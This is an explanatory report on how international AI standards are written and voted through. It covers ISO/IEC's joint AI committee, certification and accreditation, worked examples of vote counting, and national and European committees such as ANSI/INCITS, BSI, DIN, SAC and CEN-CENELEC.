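# Certification Bodies and Industry Experts in International Standard-Setting for AI

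## What standards, certification and accreditation are

An AI standard is a published document of rules or guidelines for building, testing or managing AI systems. Committees of experts, most of them company employees, draft the standard, and the standards bodies of many countries vote on it. Auditing firms then charge AI developers to check whether they meet it. Anyone who hears that a developer "meets the standard" therefore has reason to ask who wrote the rules and who did the checking.

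The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, a general vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2004). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), confirmed the guide in February 2026. Guide 2 defines a standard as a document, drafted by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use" (wording as reproduced by HZN, Croatia's national standards body). Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on a substantial issue, and need not be unanimous.

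By this definition, a developer's own safety policy is not a standard, however detailed, because nobody outside the company had to agree to it. Test suites from industry groups and guidance from government AI safety institutes are harder to classify. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which draws on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards, Roberts and Ziosi observe that such documents often do the same job as standards in practice, but they reserve the word "standard" for the output of formal consensus procedures.

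A standard, unlike a law, is not binding in itself. A company may ignore it unless a law, contract or commercial pressure gives it a strong reason to comply. Standards and regulations can still be hard to tell apart from their text alone, and HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions* lists both as kinds of "normative document".

### Four roles

Newcomers tend to run four jobs together:

- A standards development organisation (SDO) writes and publishes standards. For AI the main ones are ISO and IEC, which run a joint AI committee, along with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).
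- A certification body audits a company, product or person against a standard and, if satisfied, issues a certificate.
- An accreditation body checks the certification body and attests that it is competent to do that kind of audit.
- Legislatures make law, and regulators and courts enforce it. They alone can fine a developer or ban its product.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as any "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", which includes testing, inspection, certification and accreditation. Certification is an independent body's statement that something meets the requirements. Accreditation is an independent statement that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out specific kinds of assessment. A developer that passes an audit therefore receives a certificate, while accreditation applies to its auditor.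 Because accreditation is specific, a body accredited for information security has not thereby shown that it can audit AI.

One organisation can hold more than one of these roles. ISO/IEC use "scheme" to mean the rules that set what an assessor examines, against which requirements and by what method. A government or a trade association can own a scheme. So can a certification body, which then maintains the rules for its own audits. An accreditation body need not be part of the state, and its authority may come from government, contracts or market acceptance.

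ISO/IEC note that the assurance in a certificate "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) similarly says that a company that followed a standard can still be held responsible in court for the harm it causes. In medical malpractice trials, for example, expert witnesses help establish what conduct would have been reasonable, whether or not a standard exists.

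### Who assesses, and what they assess

ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relationship to what is being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the provider does the checking, as when an AI developer tests its own model before release. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the result, such as a bank that examines a model before buying access to it. ISO/IEC also place consumer groups and regulators in this category because they represent users. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the result.

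The resulting statement is called a declaration if a first party issues it and a certificate if a third party does. There is no special word for a second party's statement.

When a developer hires outside experts to test its model, ISO/IEC count the work as first-party if the experts act on the developer's behalf and under its control, whatever their reputation. The developer also pays a certification body, but that body counts as a third party because ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's "control or authority", and a fee alone is neither. They define impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome. This distinction seems right, since a firm can meet the definition of independence and still have a commercial reason to keep its client happy.

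Certificates also differ in what they cover. A product certificate covers a product and is based on testing or inspecting it. A certificate for a person covers what an individual, such as a welder or an auditor, has shown they can do. A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs its processes, and certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, are of this kind. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) states that an organisation adopting ISO/IEC 42001 has to show that it can evaluate and mitigate risks, document its data well and communicate clearly with partners and customers. Independent auditors can verify this.

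Such a certificate is evidence that a developer has a working process for assessing risk. It is much weaker evidence about any particular model, which could behave badly even if the company followed its process. Some experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed still thought certifying the organisation might be preferable, because developers change large language models constantly and a certificate for one version might soon mean little. This trade-off between how long a certificate stays valid and how directly it concerns the model's behaviour recurs throughout the debate on AI certification.

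### A phone charger, from committee to certificate

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a phone charger in several countries. Engineers on an IEC committee first agree on requirements, such as how well the insulation must separate mains current from the parts a hand can touch and how hot the case may become. National standards bodies then vote on the text. McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?*, give the safety of audio and video equipment as an example of such IEC work. They note that members may spend considerable time on such a standard, and that it can effectively shut non-complying products out of the market, with large benefits for consumer safety.

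The manufacturer designs the charger to meet the standard and sends samples to a laboratory. Testing, in the ISO/IEC sense, means determining a characteristic of an object by a fixed procedure, so the laboratory might run the charger at full load for a set time and record the temperature of its case. Someone then reviews whether the results are adequate, decides whether they show that the charger meets the requirements and, if they do, issues a statement saying so. The manufacturer can do all of this itself and issue a declaration. If an independent certification body makes the decision and issues the statement, the charger has a certificate.

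That certificate has a scope, which might cover one model of charger but not the cable in the same box. The certification body also repeats some of its checks at intervals, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the charger no longer meets the requirements. ISO and IEC call these repeated checks surveillance.

The accreditation body examines the competence of the laboratory and the certification body, not the charger itself. The regulator may not see the charger either, unless it does a spot check or somebody gets hurt. So a shopper who trusts the mark on the case is relying on a committee, a laboratory, a certifier and an accreditor. The shopper is also assuming that the charger in the shop is the same as the one the laboratory tested, which is usually a safe assumption with chargers.

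### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Manufacturers don't have to follow the IEC's charger standard just because the IEC published it. In practice, though, they often have little choice, because they face several kinds of pressure to comply.

Standards gain legal force most directly when a law refers to them. A legislature or regulator can make compliance with a standard compulsory, or can accept it as one of several ways to meet a legal duty. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives examples of the range. The US workplace safety regulator often refers to standards from the American National Standards Institute. The European Union mostly takes the second approach, through what it calls harmonised standards, which companies may decline to use. A government can also write a legally binding standard itself. The US federal standard for child car seats runs to more than 18,000 words and prescribes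 the temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes (71 to 82 °C).

Governments like referring to standards because they then don't have to write technical rules in fields where industry knows more than they do. The ICC, which represents business, recommends the practice but concedes that standards are no substitute for the role of governments. The Ada Lovelace Institute is more wary. It thinks the industry-led model suits car seats because the measurements and tests are well understood. But whether a dataset is "representative" may be a mathematical, legal or moral question, and it is not clear that engineers from industry should settle it.

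Buyers are another source of pressure. Roberts and Ziosi describe the "New Walmart Effect", in which a dominant retailer or manufacturer demands certificates from its suppliers, changing how the whole supply chain behaves. Public agencies can do the same through procurement. Courts add to the pressure because a judge may use a standard as a guide to reasonable behaviour, which makes it easier for a company that complied to defend itself. An insurer that covers such claims has the same reason as a buyer to ask for a certificate before setting a premium.

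So far, buyers seem to put less pressure on suppliers of advanced AI to meet standards. Customers are spread across every sector and the market for models is concentrated, so few customers have the leverage over a supplier that a large retailer has. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported that some firms had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, but said that adoption of international AI standards was generally low.

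Trade law, by contrast, binds governments and affects companies only through them. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires a government that needs a technical regulation to use relevant international standards "as a basis" for it, where such standards exist or are nearly complete. The government may depart from them if they would be an ineffective or inappropriate means to a legitimate objective, such as safety or national security. Article 2.5 gives governments an incentive to follow international standards. A regulation that accords with them and pursues one of the objectives named in the Agreement is presumed to create no unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that objects must rebut that presumption.

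Governments must also base their conformity assessment procedures on international guides where these are suitable. When deciding whether to accept a foreign assessor's results, they must take accreditation into account as a sign of competence.

The treaty's wording on standards ("shall use") is stronger than the encouragement Roberts and Ziosi describe, but they are right that the exceptions are broad and that countries diverge in practice.

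The Agreement does not specify which international standards are "relevant". WTO members partly addressed this in 2000 by agreeing on Six Principles for the bodies that write them: transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; effectiveness and relevance; coherence; and attention to the constraints on developing countries. McDaniels and colleagues, who were WTO staff, report that ISO, IEC and IEEE all claim to follow the principles, but that the responsible WTO committee has no role in monitoring whether they do. In later trade talks, some governments wanted to name the relevant bodies. Others replied that this would mean endorsing everything those bodies publish without seeing it first, and the discussion lapsed. About a quarter of the 260 regional trade agreements that McDaniels and colleagues examined commit their parties to the principles, and a few of these name bodies for particular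 sectors.

Roberts and Ziosi's description of ISO, IEC and ITU as "formally recognised by the WTO" is therefore too strong if it means that their standards automatically count as the relevant ones. An AI standard from ISO has a good claim to be the relevant one, but a government could contest it or argue for one from IEEE. Article 1.3 applies the Agreement to "all products, including industrial and agricultural products". That clearly covers a phone charger, but it is less clear whether it covers an AI model that customers use over the internet as a service.

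When a product changes after approval, the Agreement limits the new assessment to what is necessary to determine whether there is still adequate confidence in the product, which suits a change such as a redesigned case for a charger.

### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers change and replace these models far faster than committees can write standards. Roberts and Ziosi report that ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop. Some properties of a model that matter for safety may be discovered only after people have begun to use it. HZN says in a note to its definition that standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience", but there is not yet much experience with the newest models.

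## How ISO, IEC and ITU are organised and how a standard is voted through

ISO and IEC are non-governmental organisations whose members are national bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. Each has one member per country, and neither admits companies or individual experts as members. An AI developer that wants to shape an international standard must therefore work through a national body or an association with a recognised place on the committee.

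The latest *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) gives both organisations a single set of procedures for the first time, replacing the separate supplements used by ISO, IEC and their joint committee on information technology. ISO (2026) told its members in May that the new edition would apply from 5 October 2026, so the AI standards in use today were approved under older rules that differed in some details.

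### Members, boards and committees

ISO and IEC each have a governing council or board and, below it, a technical management board that oversees the drafting work. This board creates and dissolves technical committees, appoints their chairs, decides which national body will run each committee's secretariat and considers appeals. A technical committee can set up subcommittees for parts of its field. Committees and subcommittees set up working groups, which write the documents.

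A new technical committee needs the support of two-thirds of the national bodies that vote, and at least five of the supporters must intend to take an active part. For each committee, a national body chooses whether to be a participating member (P-member), an observing member (O-member) or neither. P-members must vote on all formal questions and contribute to meetings. O-members receive the documents and may comment on them and attend meetings, but they cannot vote on the committee's internal business.

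A P-member that fails to vote on a draft gets a reminder and, if it does not respond satisfactorily within four weeks, becomes an O-member. A P-member can also become an O-member if it misses two meetings in a row and has no experts taking part in the work. Abstaining counts as participation, so a country with no view on a draft can abstain and keep its status.

Every national body may vote in a standard's last two ballots, whatever its status on the committee.

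### The joint AI committee

ISO and IEC cover information technology through a joint technical committee, JTC 1. Its subcommittee for AI, SC 42, produced ISO/IEC 42001. The ISO and IEC boards considered the proposal for SC 42 in November 2017, and the subcommittee first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). At that meeting, after comments from ISO's technical management board, SC 42 resolved to include societal as well as technical concerns in its programme.

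ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) gives the committee's size for the year to September 2025:

- 49 P-members and 26 O-members, about 15% more national bodies than a year earlier, with developing countries making up over a third of the total.
- More than 800 experts, of whom about 250 attend a plenary meeting, roughly half of them online.
- 40 published projects, eight of them new that year.
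- 61 active projects, 17 of them new.

The committee has probably grown since then. According to ISO's committee page, 59 of the committee's standards contribute to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, although these may not have been counted in the same way as the 40 in the business plan.

In a joint committee each country has one vote, even if it has separate national bodies for ISO and IEC. China's vote on an AI standard therefore counts the same as Ireland's. But countries can send very different numbers of people to do the drafting.

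SC 42 has five working groups of its own. In November 2024 their leaders, called convenors, came from Canada (foundational standards), the United States (data), Ireland (trustworthiness), Japan (use cases and applications) and China (computational approaches). The committee now also shares more than five joint working groups with committees in fields such as health, finance and functional safety. One of these, shared with ISO's committee on conformity assessment, deals with schemes for assessing AI systems.

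The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the secretariat of SC 42. The chair, Wael William Diab, is also American and has led the committee since its creation. ISO lists his term as ending at the end of 2027. The Directives now limit a chair to nine years in total, so the committee will presumably have a new one after that. The secretariat nominates the chair, subject to a two-thirds vote of the parent committee's P-members. ISO and IEC now encourage secretariats to consider candidates from other countries.

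The chair and the secretariat must set aside their national positions. The chair has no vote, but the chair's judgement largely determines when a draft is ready to move forward.

### The experts who draft and the bodies that vote

P-members and some outside organisations appoint experts to working groups. The experts act "in a personal capacity", not as official representatives of whoever appointed them. ISO/IEC recommend that experts keep in close contact with their national body, but an expert from Japan can argue for a text that the Japanese national body later votes against.

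A working group decides on its text by consensus, without a formal ballot, and makes recommendations to its parent committee, where only the P-members vote. At a committee meeting, the head of each national delegation, or someone they designate, casts the country's vote, and nobody may vote by proxy.

The "personal capacity" rule separates experts from the national body that appointed them. It does not require an expert who works for an AI developer to set aside the developer's interests, and the similar duty on convenors and chairs concerns national positions only. ISO and IEC also have codes of conduct, which apply to everybody in the process. Experts may sit on the national committee that decides their country's vote, so drafting and voting are less separate in practice than on paper.

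A working group may admit only experts who have registered through a national body or a liaison organisation, although its convenor can invite a guest to at most two meetings. The parent committee can cap the number of experts from each country, but it does not have to. A cap would stop a country with a large AI industry from supplying most of the experts.

### From proposal to publication

The table gives the normal route for an International Standard under the 2026 rules.

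| Stage | Document | Period | Rule for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12 weeks, which the chair may cut to 8 | Two-thirds of P-members voting, plus commitments to supply experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft | No ballot | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks for comments | Consensus among P-members, as judged by the chair |
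| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | 12 weeks, all national bodies | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft International Standard | 6 weeks, all national bodies | Same as at enquiry |
| Publication | International Standard | Within 6 weeks | No further vote |

A committee may first study an idea as a preliminary work item, for example because the technology is immature. If the committee does not turn the idea into a proposal within 24 months, the ISO or IEC secretariat cancels the item.

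To pass the proposal stage, a standard needs countries that are willing to work on it as well as vote for it. In a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five of those voting in favour must nominate experts. A country that votes against must give reasons or its vote does not count, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge their quality.

Most of the bargaining over content should happen at the committee stage. National bodies send comments on the draft, and the committee must respond to every one. If the draft changes a lot, it may go out for comment again. The chair then consults the committee manager and decides whether there is consensus. Under Guide 2, only opposition from an important part of the interests concerned prevents consensus.

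This gives the chair and the committee manager considerable discretion. They decide case by case which interests count as "concerned" and whether an objector represents an important part of them. If the objector does, they must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but sustained opposition is not a veto. If they doubt there is consensus, they may treat a two-thirds vote of P-members as enough. Objectors can appeal. Two P-members can also force a discussion at a meeting if they disagree with the secretariat's plan to move a draft forward.

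The chair may skip the committee stage, in cooperation with the secretariat and the project leader, if doing so would not compromise consensus or the quality of the document. Before the 2026 rules, the whole committee had to make this decision.

At the enquiry stage, every national body formally votes on the text. If it passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it passes but the committee makes technical changes, the new text usually needs another vote as a final draft, when ISO and IEC allow no more technical changes. Comments on the final draft are kept for the next revision. A country that notices a real problem this late can only vote against the whole document or accept the problem.

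If a draft fails at enquiry, the committee can revise it and hold another vote, take it back to the committee stage, cancel it or try to publish it as a Technical Specification. A Technical Specification has a lower status than an International Standard but can still contain requirements, and it needs approval from only two-thirds of the P-members voting in an eight-week ballot.

The standard voting and comment periods total 38 weeks, or about nine months. The rest of a project's time goes on drafting and answering comments. A project must reach the enquiry stage within 30 months of entering the work programme and the approval stage within 36, or the ISO or IEC secretariat cancels it automatically. An International Standard can get one extension, of up to a year.

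ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI, took more than four years from advisory group to publication. SC 42 set up the group in October 2019, approved a study justifying the standard in April 2020 and approved the project plan that October. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. The 38 months from project plan to publication are close to the longest a project could now take without an extension.

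The committee chooses a date until which it expects the published text to remain unchanged, and this date appears on the covers of both the enquiry draft and the final draft. The period can be up to five years for a first edition and up to 12 years each time the committee confirms the document. The committee may start a revision earlier if it sees a need, which it presumably often will for AI.

### Counting the vote

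At the enquiry and approval stages, at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes must be in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast may be against. The second count includes the votes of O-members and other national bodies.

If 40 P-members vote, 27 in favour and 13 against, and nobody else votes, support among P-members is 67.5%, just above the two-thirds needed. The draft still fails because 32.5% of the votes are against it, well over the one-quarter limit.

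If 12 O-members also vote, all in favour, support among P-members is unchanged, but the 13 votes against are now exactly 25% of the 52 cast, so the draft passes. With only 11 O-member votes in favour, it would still have failed, because 13 out of 51 is about 25.5%.

| P-members (for–against) | Other national bodies (for–against) | P-member votes in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
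| 27–13 | 0–0 | 67.5% | 32.5% | Fails |
| 27–13 | 12–0 | 67.5% | 25.0% | Passes |
| 30–10 | 0–0 | 75.0% | 25.0% | Passes |
| 30–10 | 0–1 | 75.0% | 26.8% | Fails |
| 26–14 | 26–0 | 65.0% | 21.2% | Fails |

When only P-members vote, the effective threshold is therefore three-quarters rather than two-thirds. Other countries can lower it towards two-thirds by voting in favour, but a draft that falls short of two-thirds among P-members fails however many other countries support it, as in the last row. Other countries can also defeat a draft by voting against it. In the fourth row, a single vote against from a country that took no part in the committee is enough.

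If all 49 of SC 42's P-members voted and nobody else did, a draft could pass with 12 votes against but not 13. With other national bodies also voting, a draft could pass with at most 16 P-members against, but only if at least 15 of those other bodies voted in favour and none voted against.

Abstentions and votes against submitted without technical comments do not count in either calculation. In the 27–13 example, if four of the 13 opponents abstained or gave no technical reasons, the count would become 27–9 and the draft would pass with exactly a quarter against. The committee's leaders therefore have a reason to negotiate with opponents who might settle for an abstention. A country also can't openly block a standard on purely political grounds, because it has to put its objection in technical terms. If the comments are not clearly technical and the committee's leaders cannot agree with the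 national body about them, the matter goes to the technical management board.

The 27–13 draft could also be published as a Technical Specification. The one-quarter test does not apply to those, so the draft would pass with the same P-member votes.

These rules seem to protect a minority of countries reasonably well, since about a quarter of the voters can stop a standard, but they do not directly protect minorities within a country. A consumer group or small AI company that opposes a standard cannot record its dissent in the count if its national body votes in favour.

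### Liaison organisations

Organisations that are not national bodies can take part as liaisons. They contribute text and comments but have no vote. The Directives distinguish three categories:

- Category A organisations contribute to a committee's work as a whole. They may attend its meetings, appoint experts to its working groups and propose new standards, and their experts may lead projects.
- Category B is for intergovernmental organisations that only want to stay informed.
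- Category C organisations work in a single working group. They may not lead projects or propose new ones.

Liaison organisations must be not-for-profit and have a process for reaching a common position. Those in category A must also have members worldwide or across a broad region. A single AI company cannot qualify, but an industry association can. The committee admits a liaison by a two-thirds vote of its P-members, after the ISO or IEC secretariat has consulted the national body of the country where the organisation is headquartered.

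ISO's page for SC 42 lists 26 organisations in category A, up from 23 in the 2025 business plan. They include the European Commission, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The three in category C are the European Parliament, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the TIC Council, a trade association for testing, inspection and certification companies.

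A committee must treat a liaison's comments the same way as a national body's. For an organisation with good experts and enough time, commenting may be more useful than voting, since a well-drafted clause can survive to publication and one vote among 49 rarely decides the outcome. But a liaison has little leverage if the committee rejects its comments. ISO/IEC warn committees not to assume that a liaison's refusal to back a document amounts to sustained opposition.

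### Texts written outside ISO and IEC

Some standards begin as finished documents from other organisations. Until this year, ISO and IEC brought them in mainly through a fast-track procedure or, in JTC 1, a route for what they call publicly available specifications. ISO describes a single "adoption process" that replaces both.

A P-member, the committee's secretariat or a category A liaison can propose an existing document from any source, if the organisation that published it consents. An outside organisation such as a consortium can also apply to become a "Recognized Submitter". Approval requires an eight-week ballot and a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting, and the status initially lasts two years. The organisation may then submit its own documents within an agreed scope.

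Under either arrangement, P-members vote for four weeks on whether to start the adoption, again with a two-thirds threshold. If they agree and the chair finds consensus, the document goes directly to the 12-week enquiry vote, where the usual two tests apply. Once the submitter has its status, the voting takes 16 weeks, compared with 38 weeks of voting and comment on the normal route.

In return for this speed, countries have to accept the text more or less as it stands. If the comments show that it needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends, and the document can continue only through the normal process. The original publisher may rule out that continuation in advance. The publisher keeps the copyright in its own version and may stay in charge of maintaining the document, but any revision has to go through adoption again.

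The name "publicly available specification" is still used for a more modest kind of document, which a committee can publish when the market urgently needs it. The committee may use an outside text. Approval requires an eight-week ballot and a simple majority of the P-members voting. The document can last at most six years, and it lapses if the committee has not converted it into another kind of document by then.

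These routes could matter a lot for AI, because much of the relevant expertise is in companies and consortia that already write their own documents. MLCommons could propose one of its texts directly. A developer could ask a sympathetic national body to propose the developer's safety policy, which would become an international standard if enough countries voted for it. Countries would still have a real vote, but they would have had much less say in the wording.

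### ITU and IEEE

ITU is a United Nations agency, and its members are governments. Companies can join as sector members and then submit proposals and help draft standards without going through a national body, but governments decide on texts with regulatory or policy implications. A ministry or telecoms regulator may therefore represent a country at ITU while a private standards body votes on its behalf at ISO.

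IEEE is a professional association in which countries have no votes. It runs some projects on an individual basis, with one vote per person, and others on an entity basis, with one vote per company, university or other organisation. An AI developer can thus vote in its own name on an IEEE standard, which it cannot do at ISO or IEC. IEEE tries to prevent any one interest from dominating by requiring a balance among voters, for example between producers and users.

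Both organisations are category A liaisons of SC 42. IEEE could therefore propose one of its own AI standards for adoption. Companies would already have approved the text by voting directly, but countries would have to vote for it before it could become an ISO/IEC standard.

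## National standards bodies and who holds a vote in them

In most countries, a single committee of volunteers decides how the country votes on an AI standard at ISO and IEC. Standards bodies call this a mirror committee, because it follows the work of one international committee, in this case SC 42. The conditions for joining differ a lot between countries.

### What a mirror committee does

A mirror committee recruits members, collects comments on each draft, agrees a national position, and chooses the country's representatives. Its delegates to committee meetings present the national position, but the experts it nominates to working groups are not required to do so.

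ART/1 is the AI committee of BSI, the United Kingdom's national standards body. When the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 was open for public comment in December 2022, BSI and the national accreditation body held a workshop for certification bodies. McGarr reports in *Pioneering new certification body engagement with ISO/IEC 42001* that participants sent in their comments beforehand and discussed them with committee members. BSI then passed the resolved comments to ART/1. The certification bodies could also comment on their own through an online portal.

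Such portals are now common. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN, 2025) reports that 31 of its 34 national members have one for their draft national standards. An outsider can therefore comment fairly easily, but only the committee's members decide which comments become the country's position.

### Four national designs

**United States.** ANSI, a private non-profit organisation, coordinates standards work but leaves most of it to others. For each ISO committee in which the country actively participates, ANSI accredits a mirror committee, called a technical advisory group, and appoints an organisation to run it. It chose INCITS, a standards organisation for information technology, to run the AI group, as SC 42's chair explains in ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022). INCITS is part of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association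 for technology companies.

ANSI's *International Procedures* (2025) opens membership to US organisations, government bodies, citizens and permanent residents with a direct and material interest in the work. The US branch of a foreign company also qualifies. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists 42 participants as of April 2024, including Microsoft, IBM, Apple, Nvidia, several federal agencies, two universities and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity. Nokia and Huawei take part through American subsidiaries (Huawei's is Futurewei).

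OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. The list may be incomplete, though, because it also omits Google, and a Google employee was the group's vice chair a month later, according to INCITS's *AI* page. The other officers at the time came from CertientAI, Accenture and Microsoft.

INCITS charged $2,275 a year for a seat on most of its technical committees in 2024. Companies with revenue below $3 million could ask to pay $1,340. Fees can be higher on other committees, and INCITS's *DPP Membership Fees* lists $8,500 for industry members with revenue above $10 million. Government agencies also pay. According to Federal Compass' *INCITS 2026 Annual Standards Organization Membership*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology paid about $50,800 for its 2026 INCITS membership, though that membership presumably covers much more than AI.

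ANSI requires the organisation running a group to have a procedure for waiving or reducing fees. For most companies, the fee is probably small compared with the salary of an expert who spends several weeks a year on the work.

Under ANSI's model procedures, the US position on a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting, not counting abstentions. If all 42 participants had a vote and used it, 28 could set the US position, and the 14 dissenters would not appear in ISO's count.

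The UK government recognises BSI as the national standards body. BSI is a company with a royal charter and no shareholders. It earns money from selling standards and from certification, but does not charge for committee seats. BSI traditionally prefers members nominated by organisations that represent a wider interest, such as trade associations, consumer groups and government departments. Its committees work by consensus and do not normally count votes.

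DIN, Germany's national standards body, is a registered association whose members are mostly companies. The federal government recognised it in that role in a 1975 contract. A separate organisation, DKE, represents Germany in electrical standards, so the two share the AI committee. Organisations generally pay an annual contribution to take part in DIN's committees, which aim for consensus among the interests represented.

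AFNOR, the French body, is also an association, but it works under a government decree. The decree waives the cost of joining a committee for some participants, including consumer groups, trade unions and smaller independent firms.

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), part of the government's market regulator, represents China at ISO and IEC. It also sets up the national technical committees and approves their members. An institute under the industry ministry runs the secretariat of the AI mirror committee, whose members come from companies, universities and research institutes. Chinese companies can therefore have a lot of influence over the technical content, but a government agency submits the vote.

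| Country | Who runs the national body | Who may join the AI committee | Cost of a seat | How the position is decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Private non-profit, with the committee delegated to an industry-run organisation | Any US party with a direct interest, including branches of foreign companies | $2,275 a year at the 2024 rate | Two-thirds of members voting |
| United Kingdom | Chartered company without shareholders | Mainly nominees of interested organisations | None | Consensus |
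| Germany | Registered association | Experts from interested organisations | Annual contribution | Consensus |
| China | Government agency | Members approved by SAC | The host institute is expected to fund the secretariat | Committee advice, with SAC submitting the vote |

A company has the most direct route to a vote in the United States, where it can join in its own name and the required majority is explicit. In a consensus system, a company has no counted vote, but a determined objector may be harder to override. Which system gives a large AI developer more influence probably depends on how many other members have the time and knowledge to disagree with it.

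### Balance and appeals in the United States

ANSI tries to prevent a single interest from controlling the US position. The organisation running a group must consider the balance between interest categories when it appoints members. ANSI's criteria, as reproduced in AAMI's *UNSC/IEC TAGs*, name three categories as a minimum: producers, users and general interest. (AAMI is a standards organisation for medical technology that runs some of these groups.)

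ANSI defines dominance as a position of authority or influence that comes from "superior leverage, strength, or representation". It requires a test for dominance only if an interested party claims that dominance occurred and kept other views from fair consideration.

Companies can also have more than one seat. According to AAMI, groups that follow IEC committees allow one vote per organisation, but distinct parts of an organisation may each apply if they have independent interests and can make their own decisions. ANSI has the same exception for ISO groups. The cloud and chip divisions of one company could plausibly qualify.

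Under some of the stricter rules, a member who votes against a draft must give reasons, and the group must try to resolve every objection and tell each objector what it decided. Members must also disclose whom they represent, who might not be their employer. If someone takes part as an individual, anyone interested can ask for the names of organisations that specifically fund their participation, which should make it harder for a consultant to hide a client.

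An appeal under ANSI's model procedures goes through several steps:

1. The objector files a written complaint within 15 working days of the action.
2. The organisation running the group replies within 21 days.
3. If the objector is still dissatisfied, they have 15 days to say so. Three people with no direct involvement in the dispute then hear the case, with at least 15 days' notice.
4. The panel gives a written decision within 30 days.
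5. The losing side can appeal to ANSI's Executive Standards Council, and ANSI also has an Appeals Board for final appeals.

If the first hearing took place as soon as the notice period ended and every other step took the full time allowed, the panel would decide about 12 weeks after the complaint, which is longer than ISO's ballot on a final draft. ANSI has a faster procedure for tight deadlines, but an appeal does not automatically delay the US vote if the delay would mean missing ISO's deadline, so an objector could win after the vote has been cast.

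Appeals cover only procedure, including whether a technical issue received due process. A consumer group that got a fair hearing and lost the vote cannot appeal on the grounds that the standard is weak.

The more basic limitation is that balance rules depend on who participates. ANSI can require open participation and a fee waiver, but it can't make a charity spend a hundred hours on a draft. Having three broad categories also doesn't guarantee different opinions, because a bank that uses AI models may want light requirements as much as the developer that sells them.

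### How CEN and CENELEC weight national votes

European standards matter a lot for AI because some of them gain legal effect under EU law. CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, are each made up of national bodies from 34 countries. Each country has a single delegation on JTC 21, their joint committee for AI. CEN and CENELEC each have four national members from countries in geographical Europe but outside the EU's single market. One of these is BSI, the UK's national body, so the UK kept its vote after Brexit. Türkiye also has a vote.

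 The other 29 members come from the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

At ISO, Germany and Ireland have one vote each. CEN-CENELEC (2026) use weighted votes to approve a European standard, and the two organisations weight them differently:

- In CEN, at least 55% of the members voting must be in favour, and their countries must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Germany counts for 13.3% of the total population and Ireland for 0.9%.
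- In CENELEC, a simple majority must be in favour, with at least 71% of the weighted votes. The weights are fixed. Germany, France, Italy, Türkiye and the UK have 29 each, Ireland has 7 and Malta has 3.

Neither organisation counts abstentions.

If an ordinary standard fails when all members' votes are counted, CEN and CENELEC count the EEA members' votes separately, and the standard passes if it meets the same thresholds among them. For standards that the European Commission has requested, they always make both counts. The standard passes if the EEA count is positive, and it is "pending" if only the count of all members is positive. Under CEN's *Voting policy*, the technical committee has two weeks to discuss a pending standard before it goes to the technical board, which has one delegate per member. If the board cannot reach consensus, its EEA members decide by weighted vote.

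The table shows how this would work in CEN if every member voted and only the countries in the first column were against. The percentages come from CEN's 2026 population figures.

| Against | Population in favour, all members | Population in favour, EEA only | Ordinary standard | Commission-requested standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, UK | 64.8% | 66.7% | Passes on the second count | Passes |
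| Germany, France, Austria | 74.3% | 64.7% | Passes | Pending |
| Germany, France, Italy | 66.4% | 53.7% | Passes | Pending |
| Germany, France, Italy, UK | 55.4% | 53.7% | Fails | Fails |

Austria's opposition therefore does more than the UK's to stop a standard that the Commission requested, even though the UK has more than seven times Austria's population.

The result can also depend on which organisation runs the vote. If Germany, France and Italy opposed a Commission-requested standard in CENELEC, it would pass with 78.9% of the weighted votes overall and 73.9% in the EEA. In CEN, opposition from the same three countries would leave it pending. A joint committee such as JTC 21 assigns each project to one organisation and can move it to the other by simple majority if it thinks the content calls for the move. The rule presumably exists for practical reasons, but moving a project could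 change the result of a close vote.

Losing a vote has greater consequences here than at ISO, where members need not adopt a standard nationally. If a European standard passes with all members counted, every member must normally publish it as an identical national standard and withdraw any conflicting one. If it fails that count but passes among EEA members alone, non-EEA members must do this only if they voted for it.

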